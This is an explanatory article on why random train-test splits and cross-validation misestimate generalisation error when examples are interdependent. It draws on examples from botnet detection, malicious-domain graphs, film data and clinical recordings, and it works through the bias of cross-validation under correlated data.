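# Train-test splits for interdependent data: why they misestimate generalisation when examples are not independent

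## What does a held-out test set assume about the data?

A train-test split is the standard way to judge a predictive model. The developer divides a dataset in two, fits the model to one part (the training set), and measures its mistakes on the held-out part (the test set). People usually read the score as a forecast of how the model will do on new cases. The forecast is sound if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same probability distribution and that, once this distribution is known, some examples give no information about the others. Much real data is interdependent. Hosts on one computer network, documents that link to each other, scans of one patient and successive readings from one instrument carry information about one another. A held-out score on such data can be too high, too low or about right, depending on what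 the model is for.

### Examples, loss and intended use

Ships with echo sounders map the ocean floor, and some of their depth readings are bad. *Experimental design for bathymetry editing* (Alafate, Freund and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for finding the bad ones in a collection of more than 400 million. Each reading is an example that pairs an input X (the measurement and facts about it, such as the ship's position) with a label Y (a human editor's verdict, "good" or "bad"). The model is a function f that turns an input into a prediction f(X). A loss function L(Y, f(X)) measures how wrong the prediction is. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate.

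The intended use is the set of cases on which the model will run, including how those cases relate to the training data. The generalisation error is the expected loss on them:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where (X, Y) follows the distribution of the intended use. Nobody can compute this number directly, because the cases do not exist yet or have no labels yet. The test set stands in for them.

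It matters a great deal how future cases will relate to the training data, but this is easy to leave vague. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise working out what will be new at deployment before splitting the data. The new case might be another brain recording from a patient already in the training set, or a recording from someone who is not in it. If the model is meant for new people, they note, 600 recordings from 30 people amount to 30 independent units.

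### Why the average test loss is unbiased

In a random split, chance alone decides which side each example goes to. Suppose the developer has fitted f on a training set T and has m test examples left over. Given T, the expected test score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(Y_j, f(X_j)) \,\Big|\, T\Big] = \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y_j, f(X_j)) \,\big|\, T\big] = R(f).$$

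The first equality holds for any data, because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations. The second uses the i.i.d. assumption twice: each test example must be independent of the training set, and it must follow the same distribution as future cases. If both conditions hold, the score is unbiased, meaning that individual scores may be too high or too low but their errors average to zero.

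The requirement about the training set is a little stricter than necessary. The test cases only need to relate to the training data in the same way as future cases will. Yuval and Rosset (2025) prove in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* that this condition is sufficient for cross-validation under any loss. If the test cases are closer to the training data than future cases will be, the model can predict them better because of similarities that future cases will lack, and the score is optimistically biased.

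Nothing in the derivation required the test examples to be independent of one another. A thousand copies of a single randomly drawn case would still give an unbiased score, and a nearly worthless one. Independence among the test cases matters for the precision of the score. Write σ² for the variance of the loss on one test case. For a fixed model,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(L_j, L_k),$$

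and under independence all the covariances are zero, which leaves σ²/m.

If a model has an error rate of 10% on 1,000 independent test cases, each loss is 0 or 1 and has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 8.1% to 11.9%. If a model that fails on one case also tends to fail on related cases, the covariances between losses are positive and the true variance of the error rate is larger. The standard error computed from σ²/m is still 0.95 points, so the interval is too narrow, and readers can't tell this from the reported result.

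A test set can fail in three ways. Its cases can be related to the training data differently from the cases the model will meet in use, they can depend on each other, or they can come from a distribution the model will not meet in use. A dataset may have all three problems or only some of them, so a score can be badly biased but have a plausible error bar, or be unbiased but have an error bar several times too small.

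### Cross-validation

A single split uses part of the data only for testing. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by using every example for both training and testing. The developer randomly divides the data into K equal parts, called folds (commonly five or ten), trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The cross-validated score is the average of all the test losses.

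The unbiasedness argument also applies to K-fold cross-validation, but the score averages over K slightly different models, each fitted to a fraction (K − 1)/K of the data. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, therefore define the target as the expected loss on a held-out case of a model fitted to that smaller number of other cases. Since more data usually helps, the score tends to slightly overstate the error of a final model trained on all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many hypothetical training sets better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand. A researcher comparing two learning methods may want that average, but a hospital about to install one particular model would rather know that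 model's error.

Error bars are harder to calculate for cross-validation than for a single split. Each example helps train the models tested on the other folds, so the losses in different folds are correlated even when the data are i.i.d. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals built to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked the usual interval on 2,047 tabular datasets and found that intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% had an actual coverage of 55%. O'Connell and Speiser give an exact formula for the variance, which separates the part due to the sample from the part due to the random split. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation keeps the second part small because it uses no example more often than any other for training or for testing. Their theorems, like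 nearly all the theory in this area, assume an i.i.d. sample.

### Exchangeable examples

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. and suits random splitting better. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples are not always i.i.d. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) illustrates this with a box containing two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that lands heads with probability 0.1. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. The probability of two heads is 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. Two tails also have probability 0.41, while heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09.

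The tosses are exchangeable because swapping their order doesn't change their joint probability, but they are not independent. Before any toss, the chance of heads is 0.5. After one head, the chance of another is 0.41/0.5, or 82%, because the first toss is evidence about which coin it was. If we already knew which coin it was, the first toss would give us no information about the second.

De Finetti's theorem, which *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) restates, holds that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, as if a coin were picked at random from coins with different biases and then tossed forever. (Finite sequences can be exchangeable without being such mixtures, for instance draws without replacement from a small urn.) In practice, the coin corresponds to an unrecorded condition that the examples share. *The Statistical Compass*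 (2026) mentions batches, donors and laboratory plates.

Now suppose someone tosses the chosen coin 2,000 times, trains a model on a random half of the tosses, and tests it on the other half. The model can do no better than predict the more common face, so its error rate is about 10%. That figure is correct for further tosses of the same coin, but the model will be wrong half the time on coins newly drawn from the box. Shuffling makes the 2,000 rows exchangeable with one another, but it doesn't affect whether the next case is exchangeable with them.

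The right split depends on the intended use, so two people with the same file can need different splits. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark paper on tabular data, describes Alice, who looks for fraud among past transactions, and Bob, who wants to stop fraud in new ones. Alice's unlabelled transactions come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, so a random split suits her purpose even though the transactions depend on each other. A temporal split, which trains on earlier examples and tests on later ones, would understate her model's performance. Bob needs the temporal split because a random one would let his model train on transactions later than the ones in the test set.

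### Dependence and drift

Bob's difficulty may have two sources. Transactions close in time may be dependent, for instance because one stolen card produced several of them. Fraud may also change from year to year. This is drift, a change over time in the distribution that the examples come from, and it can occur even when the examples are independent. For example, if transactions are unrelated to each other but the fraud rate climbs from 1% in January to 3% in December, a random split gives both the training and test sets a fraud rate of about 2%. The test score then describes performance in an average month of the past year, not next January, even though the transactions are independent.

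The ocean-floor readings are dependent and also differ in distribution, though between organisations rather than over time. Alafate and colleagues began with a random split and got an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9975 on the test set. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Performance dropped sharply on cruises that were not in the training set. Editors tend to mark long stretches of readings as good or bad, so nearly every test reading had neighbours in the training set with the same label, and the model could score well by learning where the bad stretches were. Assigning each cruise entirely to the training set or the test set removed this advantage. The data still differed between the 17 organisations that had collected it, with the share of bad readings ranging from under 0.01% to 13.12%. Some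 models trained on one organisation's readings scored an AUC of 0.5 or less on another's.

The effect of drift depends on the data. In Roth's experiments, ignoring time order raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 on datasets with genuine time structure and by close to nothing on the others.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model has information during training or testing that it would not have in its intended use. The term covers quite different mistakes. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. By mid-2024, according to Roth, their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

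Test scores can mislead because of how developers use the test set. A developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the best test score has tuned on the test set, and that score is partly due to luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives theoretical estimates of the error. If k models are chosen without looking at the n test cases, their scores differ from their true performance by on the order of √(log(k)/n). If the developer uses earlier scores to guide later choices, the bias can reach the order of √(k/n). With 100 models and 10,000 test cases, and ignoring constants, that is roughly 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. In Roth's experiments, choosing among model configurations by their test performance raised the AUC by 0.040 on average.

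Preprocessing the whole dataset before splitting it is another such fault, and it does more harm when it uses the labels. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran leaky and clean versions of the same pipeline on the same splits of eight datasets. Rescaling the inputs, or filling in missing values, with statistics from the full dataset had almost no effect. Choosing features with the help of the test labels added 1.93 points of AUC (on a scale of 100). Target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average label of its members, added 2.42 points when it included the test labels. The effect was largest for rare categories, where a test case's own label makes up much of the average. It was 5.87 points with about two examples per category and 0.61 with fifty. A model may also use an input that it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted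 high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

Leakage through related examples can occur even when the developer split the data first, fitted every preprocessing step on the training set alone and used the test set only once. The test set may still contain neighbours, copies or relatives of training examples. Exact duplicates are the simplest case. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test examples into the training set, the AUC rose by 1.52 points. That figure is a poor guide to the effect of other related examples, because Sharma's benchmark excludes records that share a person or other source, and Roth treats the effect of groups as largely an open question. Roth also points out that when data are grouped in this way, random folds put related examples on both sides of the split, so the "clean" pipeline in such a comparison already benefits from this leakage.

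Training and test examples can be related without this being an error. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for claims about cases that depend on the training data in the same way as the test cases do. Someone auditing the code can find a scaler fitted before the split, but to find leakage from related examples, they need to know which examples are related and whether the cases in the intended use will also be related to the training data.

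## How do hosts, documents and other objects come to depend on one another?

Examples can depend on one another because they share a cause, are directly linked, or are close together in time or space, or because one is a copy of another. Two examples may be related in several of these ways at once.

### Four sources of dependence

The people who run a network affect the infection risk of every computer on it. In *Using uncleanliness to predict future botnet addresses*, Collins, Shimeall and colleagues describe two imaginary institutions. One has a strict firewall and reinstalls every machine from a clean, patched copy each night. The other has no firewall and no list of its machines. Automated attacks try any machine they can reach, so a host's risk of infection depends mostly on how well its institution protects it. An infected host at the second institution is therefore evidence that others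 there are infected too, even if no host infected another.

To test this idea, Collins and colleagues compared 621,861 addresses of machines in botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely, with random samples of active addresses. The botnet addresses fell into fewer blocks of neighbouring addresses. For some block sizes, a list of 186 bots from May 2006 was also better than random addresses at predicting which blocks would contain bots, spammers and scanners that October. The list did not help predict phishing sites, although earlier phishing sites did. How strongly hosts depend on one another therefore varies with the label the model predicts.

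Devices from the same vendor can be infected through a common cause even when they are on different networks. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) warned of streaming boxes, projectors and digital picture frames that criminals had infected before sale or during set-up. Google put the number of compromised devices at more than 10 million. Even if two boxes from the same vendor are in different countries and never exchange data, an infection in one is evidence that the other may be infected too.

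Web pages tend to link directly to other pages on related topics. Jensen, Neville and Gallagher, in *Why Collective Inference Improves Relational Classification*, cite an earlier study of web pages in which information from linked pages cut the classification error from 68% to 21%. In their own experiment, they predicted where in a yeast cell the product of a gene is found. A model that used only the gene's functions was wrong 44.6% of the time. Adding the functions of interacting genes barely reduced the error (to 43.9%), but taking account of their locations, the label being predicted, cut it to 30.6%. On a computer network, hosts may be linked through a third object, as when several infected hosts contact the same server for instructions.

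Copying produces examples that look different but share everything that matters for the label. *Mapping the Internet* (Mandlík, 2020), a master's thesis on machine learning for networks, describes malware with encrypted or polymorphic (self-varying) code. Attackers can generate many files from one program, each with a different digital fingerprint but the same behaviour. A collection of 10,000 malware files may therefore contain far fewer than 10,000 distinct programs, and deleting exact duplicates would leave nearly all the variants. Successive drafts of a contract raise the same problem, since a label that is right for one draft is usually right for the next.

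The most familiar source of dependence is closeness in time. A share's price today is a good guide to its price tomorrow, and one week of internet traffic resembles the next. In *Malicious Internet Entity Detection Using Local Graph Inference*, Mandlík, Pevný and colleagues (2024) trained a detector of malicious domains on one week of traffic and then on eight, with the same number of training steps. On one test week, the seven extra weeks raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.988 but lowered average precision, which summarises how many of the model's highest-ranked domains are malicious, from 0.688 to 0.637. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that traffic in different weeks is highly correlated. Closeness in space also creates dependence, as between neighbouring depth readings along a ship's track.

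### Mandlík's malicious domains

Mandlík's thesis uses internet domains to show why dependence is both useful and awkward. The task is to observe a computer network and classify each domain that its users connect to as malicious or benign. A conventional classifier looks at each domain in isolation, using features such as the letter sequences in its address and its entry in WHOIS, the public register of domain owners. It therefore misses the evidence in which computers connect to which domains. A computer that catches malware over the network typically downloads it from one server and then contacts another for instructions. If the first server's domain is blacklisted as malicious, the computer's connections to both servers are a reason to suspect the second domain.

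The method in the thesis turns such evidence into a graph in which an edge joins two domains if at least one computer contacted both. Ten further graphs join domains that share something else, such as an IP address, a security certificate or a registrant's email address. The model's inputs for a domain include how many contacts it shares with each neighbour and whether that neighbour is on the blacklist. In the 2024 experiments, adding the other ten graphs to the first raised the average precision of one version of the model from 0.221 to 0.638.

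Suppose a random split puts the two servers' domains on opposite sides. The blacklist entry for the first is then both a training label and an input for predicting the second. Whether this is a fault depends on the intended use. A security team that wants to extend its blacklist will have such entries when it runs the model, but a team facing a new group of attackers will not.

The developer could delete every edge between the two sides, but then each domain would have fewer neighbours than it really has, and the model would be tested on a network unlike the one where it will run. Keeping connected domains together would put nearly everything on one side, because popular domains are neighbours of most other domains and a few steps along the graph lead from almost any domain to any other. Mandlík writes that it is "not clear how to disentangle the interdependent system" into training and test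 sets that both preserve the true distribution.

Mandlík also argues more broadly in the thesis that variants of one malware program, hardware from one vendor and hosts in one network are all "very dependent", and that in such cases statistical guarantees that assume i.i.d. data are "rendered void". He offers no proof or measurement of what is lost. A theorem proves nothing about data that violate its assumptions, but its conclusion may still hold, because the average test loss is unbiased whenever the test cases relate to the training data as future cases will. The claim therefore needs checking separately for the score and for its error bar.

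For his own experiments, Mandlík chose a split that suits a team extending its blacklist. The blacklist he used covered 335 malicious campaigns, and about 500 of its domains appeared in each week's traffic. He divided each campaign's domains into several parts, hid one part at a time, and let the model use the rest. Most hidden domains therefore still had others from the same campaign on the visible blacklist. As he notes, finding more members of a known campaign is easier than discovering a new one.

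The same domain could also appear in both training and test weeks, so the model might have memorised it. To check, Mandlík and colleagues withheld the labels of some malicious domains throughout training, then used only those as the malicious cases in the test. On one test week, the AUC fell from 0.988 to 0.951 and average precision from 0.637 to 0.445. Part of the drop in average precision is an artefact, because that measure tends to fall when malicious cases become rarer. The withheld domains were sampled from the known campaigns in proportion to their size, so the check can show how the model does on new domains but not on a new campaign.

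### Concentrated linkage and relational autocorrelation

*Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning* (Jensen and Neville, 2002) defines two measures of dependence in linked data. Concentrated linkage is how much objects share neighbours, and relational autocorrelation is how similar the labels of linked objects are. The paper's main example is a set of 1,383 films released in the United States between 1995 and 2000, linked to studios, directors, producers and actors. The label is whether a film took more than $2 million on its opening weekend.

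Let X be the set of films and Y the set of studios. Write d(x) for the number of studios linked to film x, and d(y) for the number of films linked to studio y. The concentrated linkage of one film, and of the whole set, is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{d(x)^2}\sum_{y \text{ linked to } x}\frac{d(y)-1}{d(y)}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} L(x).$$

The fraction inside the first sum is 0 for a studio with a single film and approaches 1 as the studio makes more films. Dividing by d(x) once gives the average over the film's neighbours. Dividing a second time lowers the value for films with many neighbours, because no single neighbour is likely to have much influence on them. For example, a film whose only studio made five films has a linkage of 0.8. A film with ten actors who each appear in five films has a linkage through actors of 10 × 0.8/100 = 0.08.

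The formula becomes much simpler when every film has exactly one studio. A studio with d(y) films then adds (d(y) − 1)/d(y) to the total once for each film, which comes to d(y) − 1. Summing over all studios gives |X| − |Y|, so

$$L = \frac{|X|-|Y|}{|X|}.$$

With five films and two studios, L = (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. L is the same whether the studios made three films and two films or four and one, so it does not reflect how unevenly the films are divided. The real data had 1,383 films and 128 studios, so L = (1,383 − 128)/1,383 ≈ 0.91, the value that Jensen and Neville report.

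Relational autocorrelation is the correlation between the values of one attribute f on different objects that a given kind of path connects:

$$C' = \mathrm{corr}\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big) \quad \text{over all connected pairs with } x_i \neq x_j.$$

For studios, the path runs from a film to its studio and then to another film by that studio. Jensen and Neville measure the correlation with Pearson's corrected contingency coefficient, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the values always match). It gives higher values than the ordinary correlation coefficient. For a yes-or-no label, 0.47 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35, and 0.65 to about 0.52.

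| Films linked through | Concentrated linkage | Autocorrelation of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Studios | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Directors | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Producers | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Actors | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Receipts have higher autocorrelation among films that share a director than among films that share a studio, but few directors made several films in the sample. The weaker correlation through studios affects nearly every film, so studios are the larger concern when splitting this dataset. Concentrated linkage can be extreme in other fields too. Jensen and Neville found that nearly all the publicly traded banking and chemical companies they studied used one of seven accounting firms.

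### Links without dependence

Links alone do no harm. Jensen and Neville showed this with an experiment on feature selection, the step in which a learning algorithm chooses which inputs to use. In each of 1,000 trials, they gave every film, studio, director, producer and actor a random yes-or-no attribute. An algorithm then picked the type of object whose attribute seemed to predict receipts best. None of the attributes had any real predictive value, so the algorithm should have picked each type in about a fifth of the trials, but it picked studios in 74% of them.

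Jensen and Neville then kept every link but replaced the real receipts with random ones. Studios now won 21% of the time, about as often as they should. With the real receipts, a studio's films tended to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size was smaller than the number of films. A chance match between the studio's attribute and its success was repeated across all its films and looked like strong evidence. The random receipts removed the correlation between a studio's films, so the advantage disappeared.

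The same applies to a test set. Suppose a test film shares its studio with 50 training films. If receipts within a studio are unrelated, those 50 films help the model predict the test film's receipts no more than any other 50 films would. If the model's errors on linked films are also unrelated, the covariances in the formula for the score's variance are zero, and the usual error bar is correct.

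A model's errors on different hosts can be related even when the hosts' labels are not. If hosts are infected at random but one company runs a backup program whose traffic looks like a bot's, a model may raise false alarms on most of that company's hosts. Its error rate on a test set would then depend heavily on whether the set includes that company.

The homophily ratio is a common modern measure of label agreement. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as the share of links that join objects with the same label. Linked objects can be dependent even when this ratio is low. If every link joined a malicious host to a benign one, the ratio would be 0, yet each host's label would determine the other's. If the two labels were equally common and the labels of linked objects were independent, the ratio would be about 0.5.

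The ratio also depends on which links an analyst counts. *Gaussian Relational Graph Transformer* (2026) reports values between 0.13 and 0.25 for seven prediction tasks on relational databases, which store data in linked tables. *Relatron* (2026), however, argues that the ordinary ratio is ill-defined for such data because the labels usually belong to one table while the links run between tables. It instead adds paths between labelled objects of the same type, much as Jensen and Neville compared films through their studios.

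### Unrecorded sources

Both of Jensen and Neville's measures require a record of the links. In a footnote, they assume that their data include every link that could make examples dependent. Few datasets meet that standard. In a companion paper, *Data Mining in Social Networks* (2002), they mention "crypto-sequels", films that reuse the stars and much of the plot of an earlier film without openly continuing its story. Reviewers described *You've Got Mail* (1998) as a crypto-sequel to *Sleepless in Seattle* (1993). A database may link a film to its official remakes but not to its crypto-sequels.

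Collins and colleagues had a similar problem. They wanted to know whether infected hosts cluster by institution, but they did not know where one institution's network ended and the next began, so they used address blocks of equal size. Such a block may cover parts of two well-run networks, or a small piece of a badly run one. Even exact network boundaries would not help with the infected streaming boxes, because the relevant group is the manufacturer or the supply chain, and a log of home internet addresses may not include either.

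If all the examples come from one source, such as a single hospital or company network, no analysis of the dataset can reveal the dependence this creates. Anything peculiar to that source affects every row, just as a coin's unknown bias affects every toss, and the dataset has no rows from elsewhere for comparison.

If the examples come from several sources, the differences between sources leave traces in the data, but an analyst can't calculate how strongly losses are correlated within a group without knowing which examples belong to it. Analysts can sometimes guess the groups from similar inputs. Variants of a malware program may behave alike, for instance, but two patients of the same doctor may have nothing in common in their records except the doctor's habits of diagnosis. Anonymisation can make guessing harder by removing the names, serial numbers and registration details that would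 have shown which examples belong together.

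## When does a random split give the wrong answer, and in which direction?

A random split overestimates how well the model will perform if future cases will be less closely related to the training data than the test cases are. If future cases will come from groups in the training data, a grouped split, which puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, underestimates performance.

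### How a model comes to score too well

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains the optimism with an invented study of Parkinson's disease. Each of the four participants walks at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten recordings, and a model has to tell from speed alone whether a recording comes from a patient.

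Suppose the developer holds out one recording at a time, leaving the same person's nine other recordings in the training set. A test recording at 0.4 metres per second matches nine training recordings labelled "healthy" and none labelled "patient", so the model calls it healthy. It gets every other recording right in the same way. Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50% when the developer instead holds out one person at a time, because one of the patients walks faster than one of the healthy people, so speed does not separate the two groups. The score of 100% would be correct for further recordings of the same four people, but it is useless to a clinic that wants to diagnose other people.

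Such a score depends on five conditions. All of one person's recordings have the same diagnosis. The speed identifies the person. The model is flexible enough to learn a separate answer for each person. The random split leaves recordings of every person in the training set, so what the model has learned about individuals raises its test score. And the model has learned nothing about the clinic's patients. If any of these conditions is missing, the bias shrinks or disappears.

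Real measurements often reveal which person they came from. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained classifiers on a random split of movement data to identify the participant instead of the diagnosis, and the classifiers were right every time.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, simulated data with and without such clues. They created 20 artificial people, 13 labelled "patient" and 7 labelled "control", each with between 10 and 20 records of ten measurements. The disease had no effect on any measurement, so an unbiased test should give an AUC of about 0.5. When each person had their own average, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) reached 0.89 under a random split. When all the measurements came from one distribution, the model did no better than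 chance under either a random split or a split by person. In another simulation, everyone had the same average but each person's successive records were correlated, and the AUC was 0.80 under a random split and 0.57 under a split by person. Differences in how much people's measurements varied were also enough to create some bias.

Recognising an example's group helps a model only if examples in the same group agree in some way. In Jensen and Neville's film data, the studios lost their advantage when random receipts replaced the real ones, because films from the same studio no longer tended to have similar receipts. The agreement can also be in the relation between input and label, rather than in the labels. Saeb and colleagues also used phone recordings of 30 people who each sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed and descended stairs. Knowing who made a recording is almost no help in predicting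 the activity, yet the error was about 2% under a random split and at least 7% under a split by person. The model probably learned how each person walks or climbs.

A random split understates the error less when the model has trouble learning the groups. In a simulation with 4 to 32 people, Saeb and colleagues found that the gap between the random split and the split by person was largest when there were few people. With more people, it became harder to recognise any one of them from the measurements, and the gap narrowed. Even with 32 people, the random split still understated the error on new people.

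### Twenty networks of ten hosts

A simple case shows how large the bias can be and that it can have either sign. Suppose a company has measured 200 hosts, ten in each of 20 networks. The outcome might be the number of failed logins a day, on a suitable scale. For host j in network i it is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here μ is the average over all networks, b_i is an effect shared by all hosts in network i, and e_ij is noise specific to one host. The network effects have variance 4, the noise terms have variance 1, and all of them are independent with mean zero. The model predicts a host's outcome as the mean outcome of the training hosts in the same network, or as the overall mean if there are none.

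First leave out one host at a time. The model predicts the mean of the nine other hosts in the network. The network effect is in both the outcome and the prediction, so it cancels. What remains is the noise of the one host and the average noise of the other nine:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{Y})^2\big] = 1 + \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.11.$$

Now leave out one network at a time. The prediction is the mean of the 190 hosts in the other 19 networks, and nothing cancels. The error contains the network's own effect and the host's own noise, plus the average of 19 other network effects and of 190 other noise terms:

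$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{Y})^2\big] = 4 + 1 + \tfrac{4}{19} + \tfrac{1}{190} \approx 5.22.$$

We can calculate the true error of the final model, which is trained on all 200 hosts, in the same way. It is 1 + 1/10 = 1.10 for a new host in a known network and 4 + 1 + 4/20 + 1/200 = 5.205 for a host in a new network.

| What the developer leaves out | Estimated error | True error, new host in a known network | True error, host in a new network |
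|---|---|---|---|
| One host at a time | 1.11 | 1.10 | 5.21 |
| One network at a time | 5.22 | 1.10 | 5.21 |

Each estimate is within about 0.01 of the truth for one use and wrong by a factor of nearly five for the other. The 0.01 difference arises because cross-validation trains on slightly less data than the final model uses. Leaving out one host at a time is an extreme form of random splitting. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation would still give almost the same figure, about 1.12, because a test host would have around eight of its neighbours in the training set.

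The outcomes have a total variance of 5. With an error of 1.11, the model therefore appears to account for 78% of the variation between hosts, although it accounts for none of the variation in a new network.

Collecting more networks would not close this gap. With 20,000 networks of ten hosts, leaving out one host at a time would still give an error estimate of 1.11, while the true error in a new network would be 5.00. Saeb and colleagues saw the gap shrink as they added people because their model had to infer from the measurements which person each record came from. The model here is given each host's network, however many networks there are.

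Weakening the network effect closes the gap. If its variance is v instead of 4, leaving out one host still gives an estimated error of 1.11, and the true error in a new network is about 1.005 + 1.05v. The two are equal when v is about 0.10. With no network effect, the random split is slightly pessimistic for new networks (1.11 against 1.005), because the model averages only nine noisy hosts to predict for a known network but averages all the hosts to predict for a new one.

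The bias is also smaller for a less flexible model. For a model that ignores networks and always predicts the mean of all the hosts it knows, leaving out one host at a time gives an error of 4.84, while the true error in a new network is 5.21. The gap of about 0.36 remains because nine of the 199 training hosts share the test host's network effect and pull the overall mean slightly towards it.

### A condition for an unbiased score

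Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, give a general condition under which cross-validation has no bias. Write T_k for the held-out fold and T_{−k} for the rest of the data. Write T_te for the future cases and T_tr for the data on which the developer will train the model that meets them. The condition is that, for every fold k,

$$(T_k, T_{-k}) \;\text{ has the same joint distribution as }\; (T_{te}, T_{tr}).$$

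The word "joint" covers how the held-out cases relate to the training data as well as what they look like by themselves.

The proof is short. Take one held-out example with input x_k and label y_k, and write ŷ(x_k; T_{−k}) for the prediction of a model fitted to T_{−k}. The loss on this example is a function of x_k, y_k and T_{−k} and of nothing else, provided that the same training data always produce the same model. The expected value of a function depends only on the joint distribution of its arguments. If that distribution is the same for the held-out case as for the future case, then

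$$\mathbb{E}\,L\big(y_k, \hat{y}(x_k; T_{-k})\big) = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(y_{te}, \hat{y}(x_{te}; T_{tr})\big).$$

The cross-validated score is the average of such losses over all the examples. Each loss has the expectation on the right, which is the generalisation error, so their average has it too, and no step of the proof uses independence.

Rabinowicz and Rosset proved the result for squared error by separating the error into bias, variance and covariance and matching the parts one by one. In 2025, Yuval and Rosset gave a shorter argument that works for any loss. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the network effect has a variance of about 0.10, leaving out one host at a time happens to give the right error for new networks, even though the condition fails.

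Rabinowicz and Rosset argue that cross-validation gives a biased score only if the training folds carry more or less information about the held-out case than the training data will carry about a future case. Many researchers have assumed that dependence by itself makes ordinary cross-validation unsuitable. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts and colleagues (2017) reviewed practice in ecology and ran simulations and case studies. They recommended block cross-validation, which holds out whole blocks of related data, "wherever dependence structures exist in a dataset". Rabinowicz and Rosset reply that this is often unnecessary.

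One of Rabinowicz and Rosset's examples is a climate map. Measurements come from random points in a region, and a model fills in the rest of the map. Neighbouring points have similar values, so the measurements depend strongly on one another. Ordinary cross-validation is still unbiased, because the places the model must fill in have measured points nearby, just as a held-out point does. If the goal is to predict next year's map, cross-validation is too optimistic, because a held-out measurement shares this year's conditions with its neighbours and next year's values will not. If all the measurements come from outside hard-to-reach places, such as mountains and deep seas, the inputs in those places have a different distribution from the measured ones. They leave that case to further research.

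The disagreement is partly about what counts as new data. Roberts and colleagues found blocking better for "predicting to new data or predictor space" and for selecting causal predictors. But new data can be a measurement from a new continent or another measurement from a region the model already covers, and a random split is right for the latter.

A random split can give a biased estimate even for a model that isn't designed to learn about groups. Rabinowicz and Rosset show this with generalised least squares, a regression method that estimates only the average relation between inputs and outcome. The particular groups in the training data still affect its coefficients, and this lowers the error measured on a random split. The same effect produces the gap of 0.36 for the overall-mean model above. The choice of algorithm changes the size of the bias, but whether the condition holds depends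 only on the data and the intended use.

### The bias term

Rabinowicz and Rosset write w_cv for the amount by which cross-validation understates the error:

$$w_{cv} = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(y_{te}, \hat{y}(x_{te}; T_{tr})\big) - \mathbb{E}[CV].$$

A positive w_cv means the score is optimistic, and a negative one means it is pessimistic. T_tr is set to the same size as T_{−k} to exclude the separate effect of training on less data. A proposed corrected score, CV_c, adds an estimate of w_cv to the ordinary score.

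For the 20 networks, leaving out one host at a time means training on the other 199, which gives an expected cross-validation error of 1.111. A model trained on 199 hosts has an expected error of 5.205 in a new network, so w_cv = 5.205 − 1.111 ≈ 4.09. If the model will instead be used to predict one more host in a network with nine hosts in the training data, w_cv is zero. For a developer who leaves out whole networks but will use the model on networks in the training data, w_cv is about 1.10 − 5.22 = −4.12.

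Yuval and Rosset found a general formula for w_cv that covers many losses. It applies whenever the loss has the form

$$L(y, \hat{y}) = L_1(\hat{y}) - L_2(\hat{y})\,y + L_3(y).$$

Squared error fits, with L₂(ŷ) = 2ŷ. So does every loss for a yes-or-no label, including the plain error rate, for which L₂(ŷ) = 2ŷ − 1. Only the middle term involves the prediction and the label together. If the labels have the same distribution in cross-validation and in use, and the predictions do too, the other two terms cancel, and

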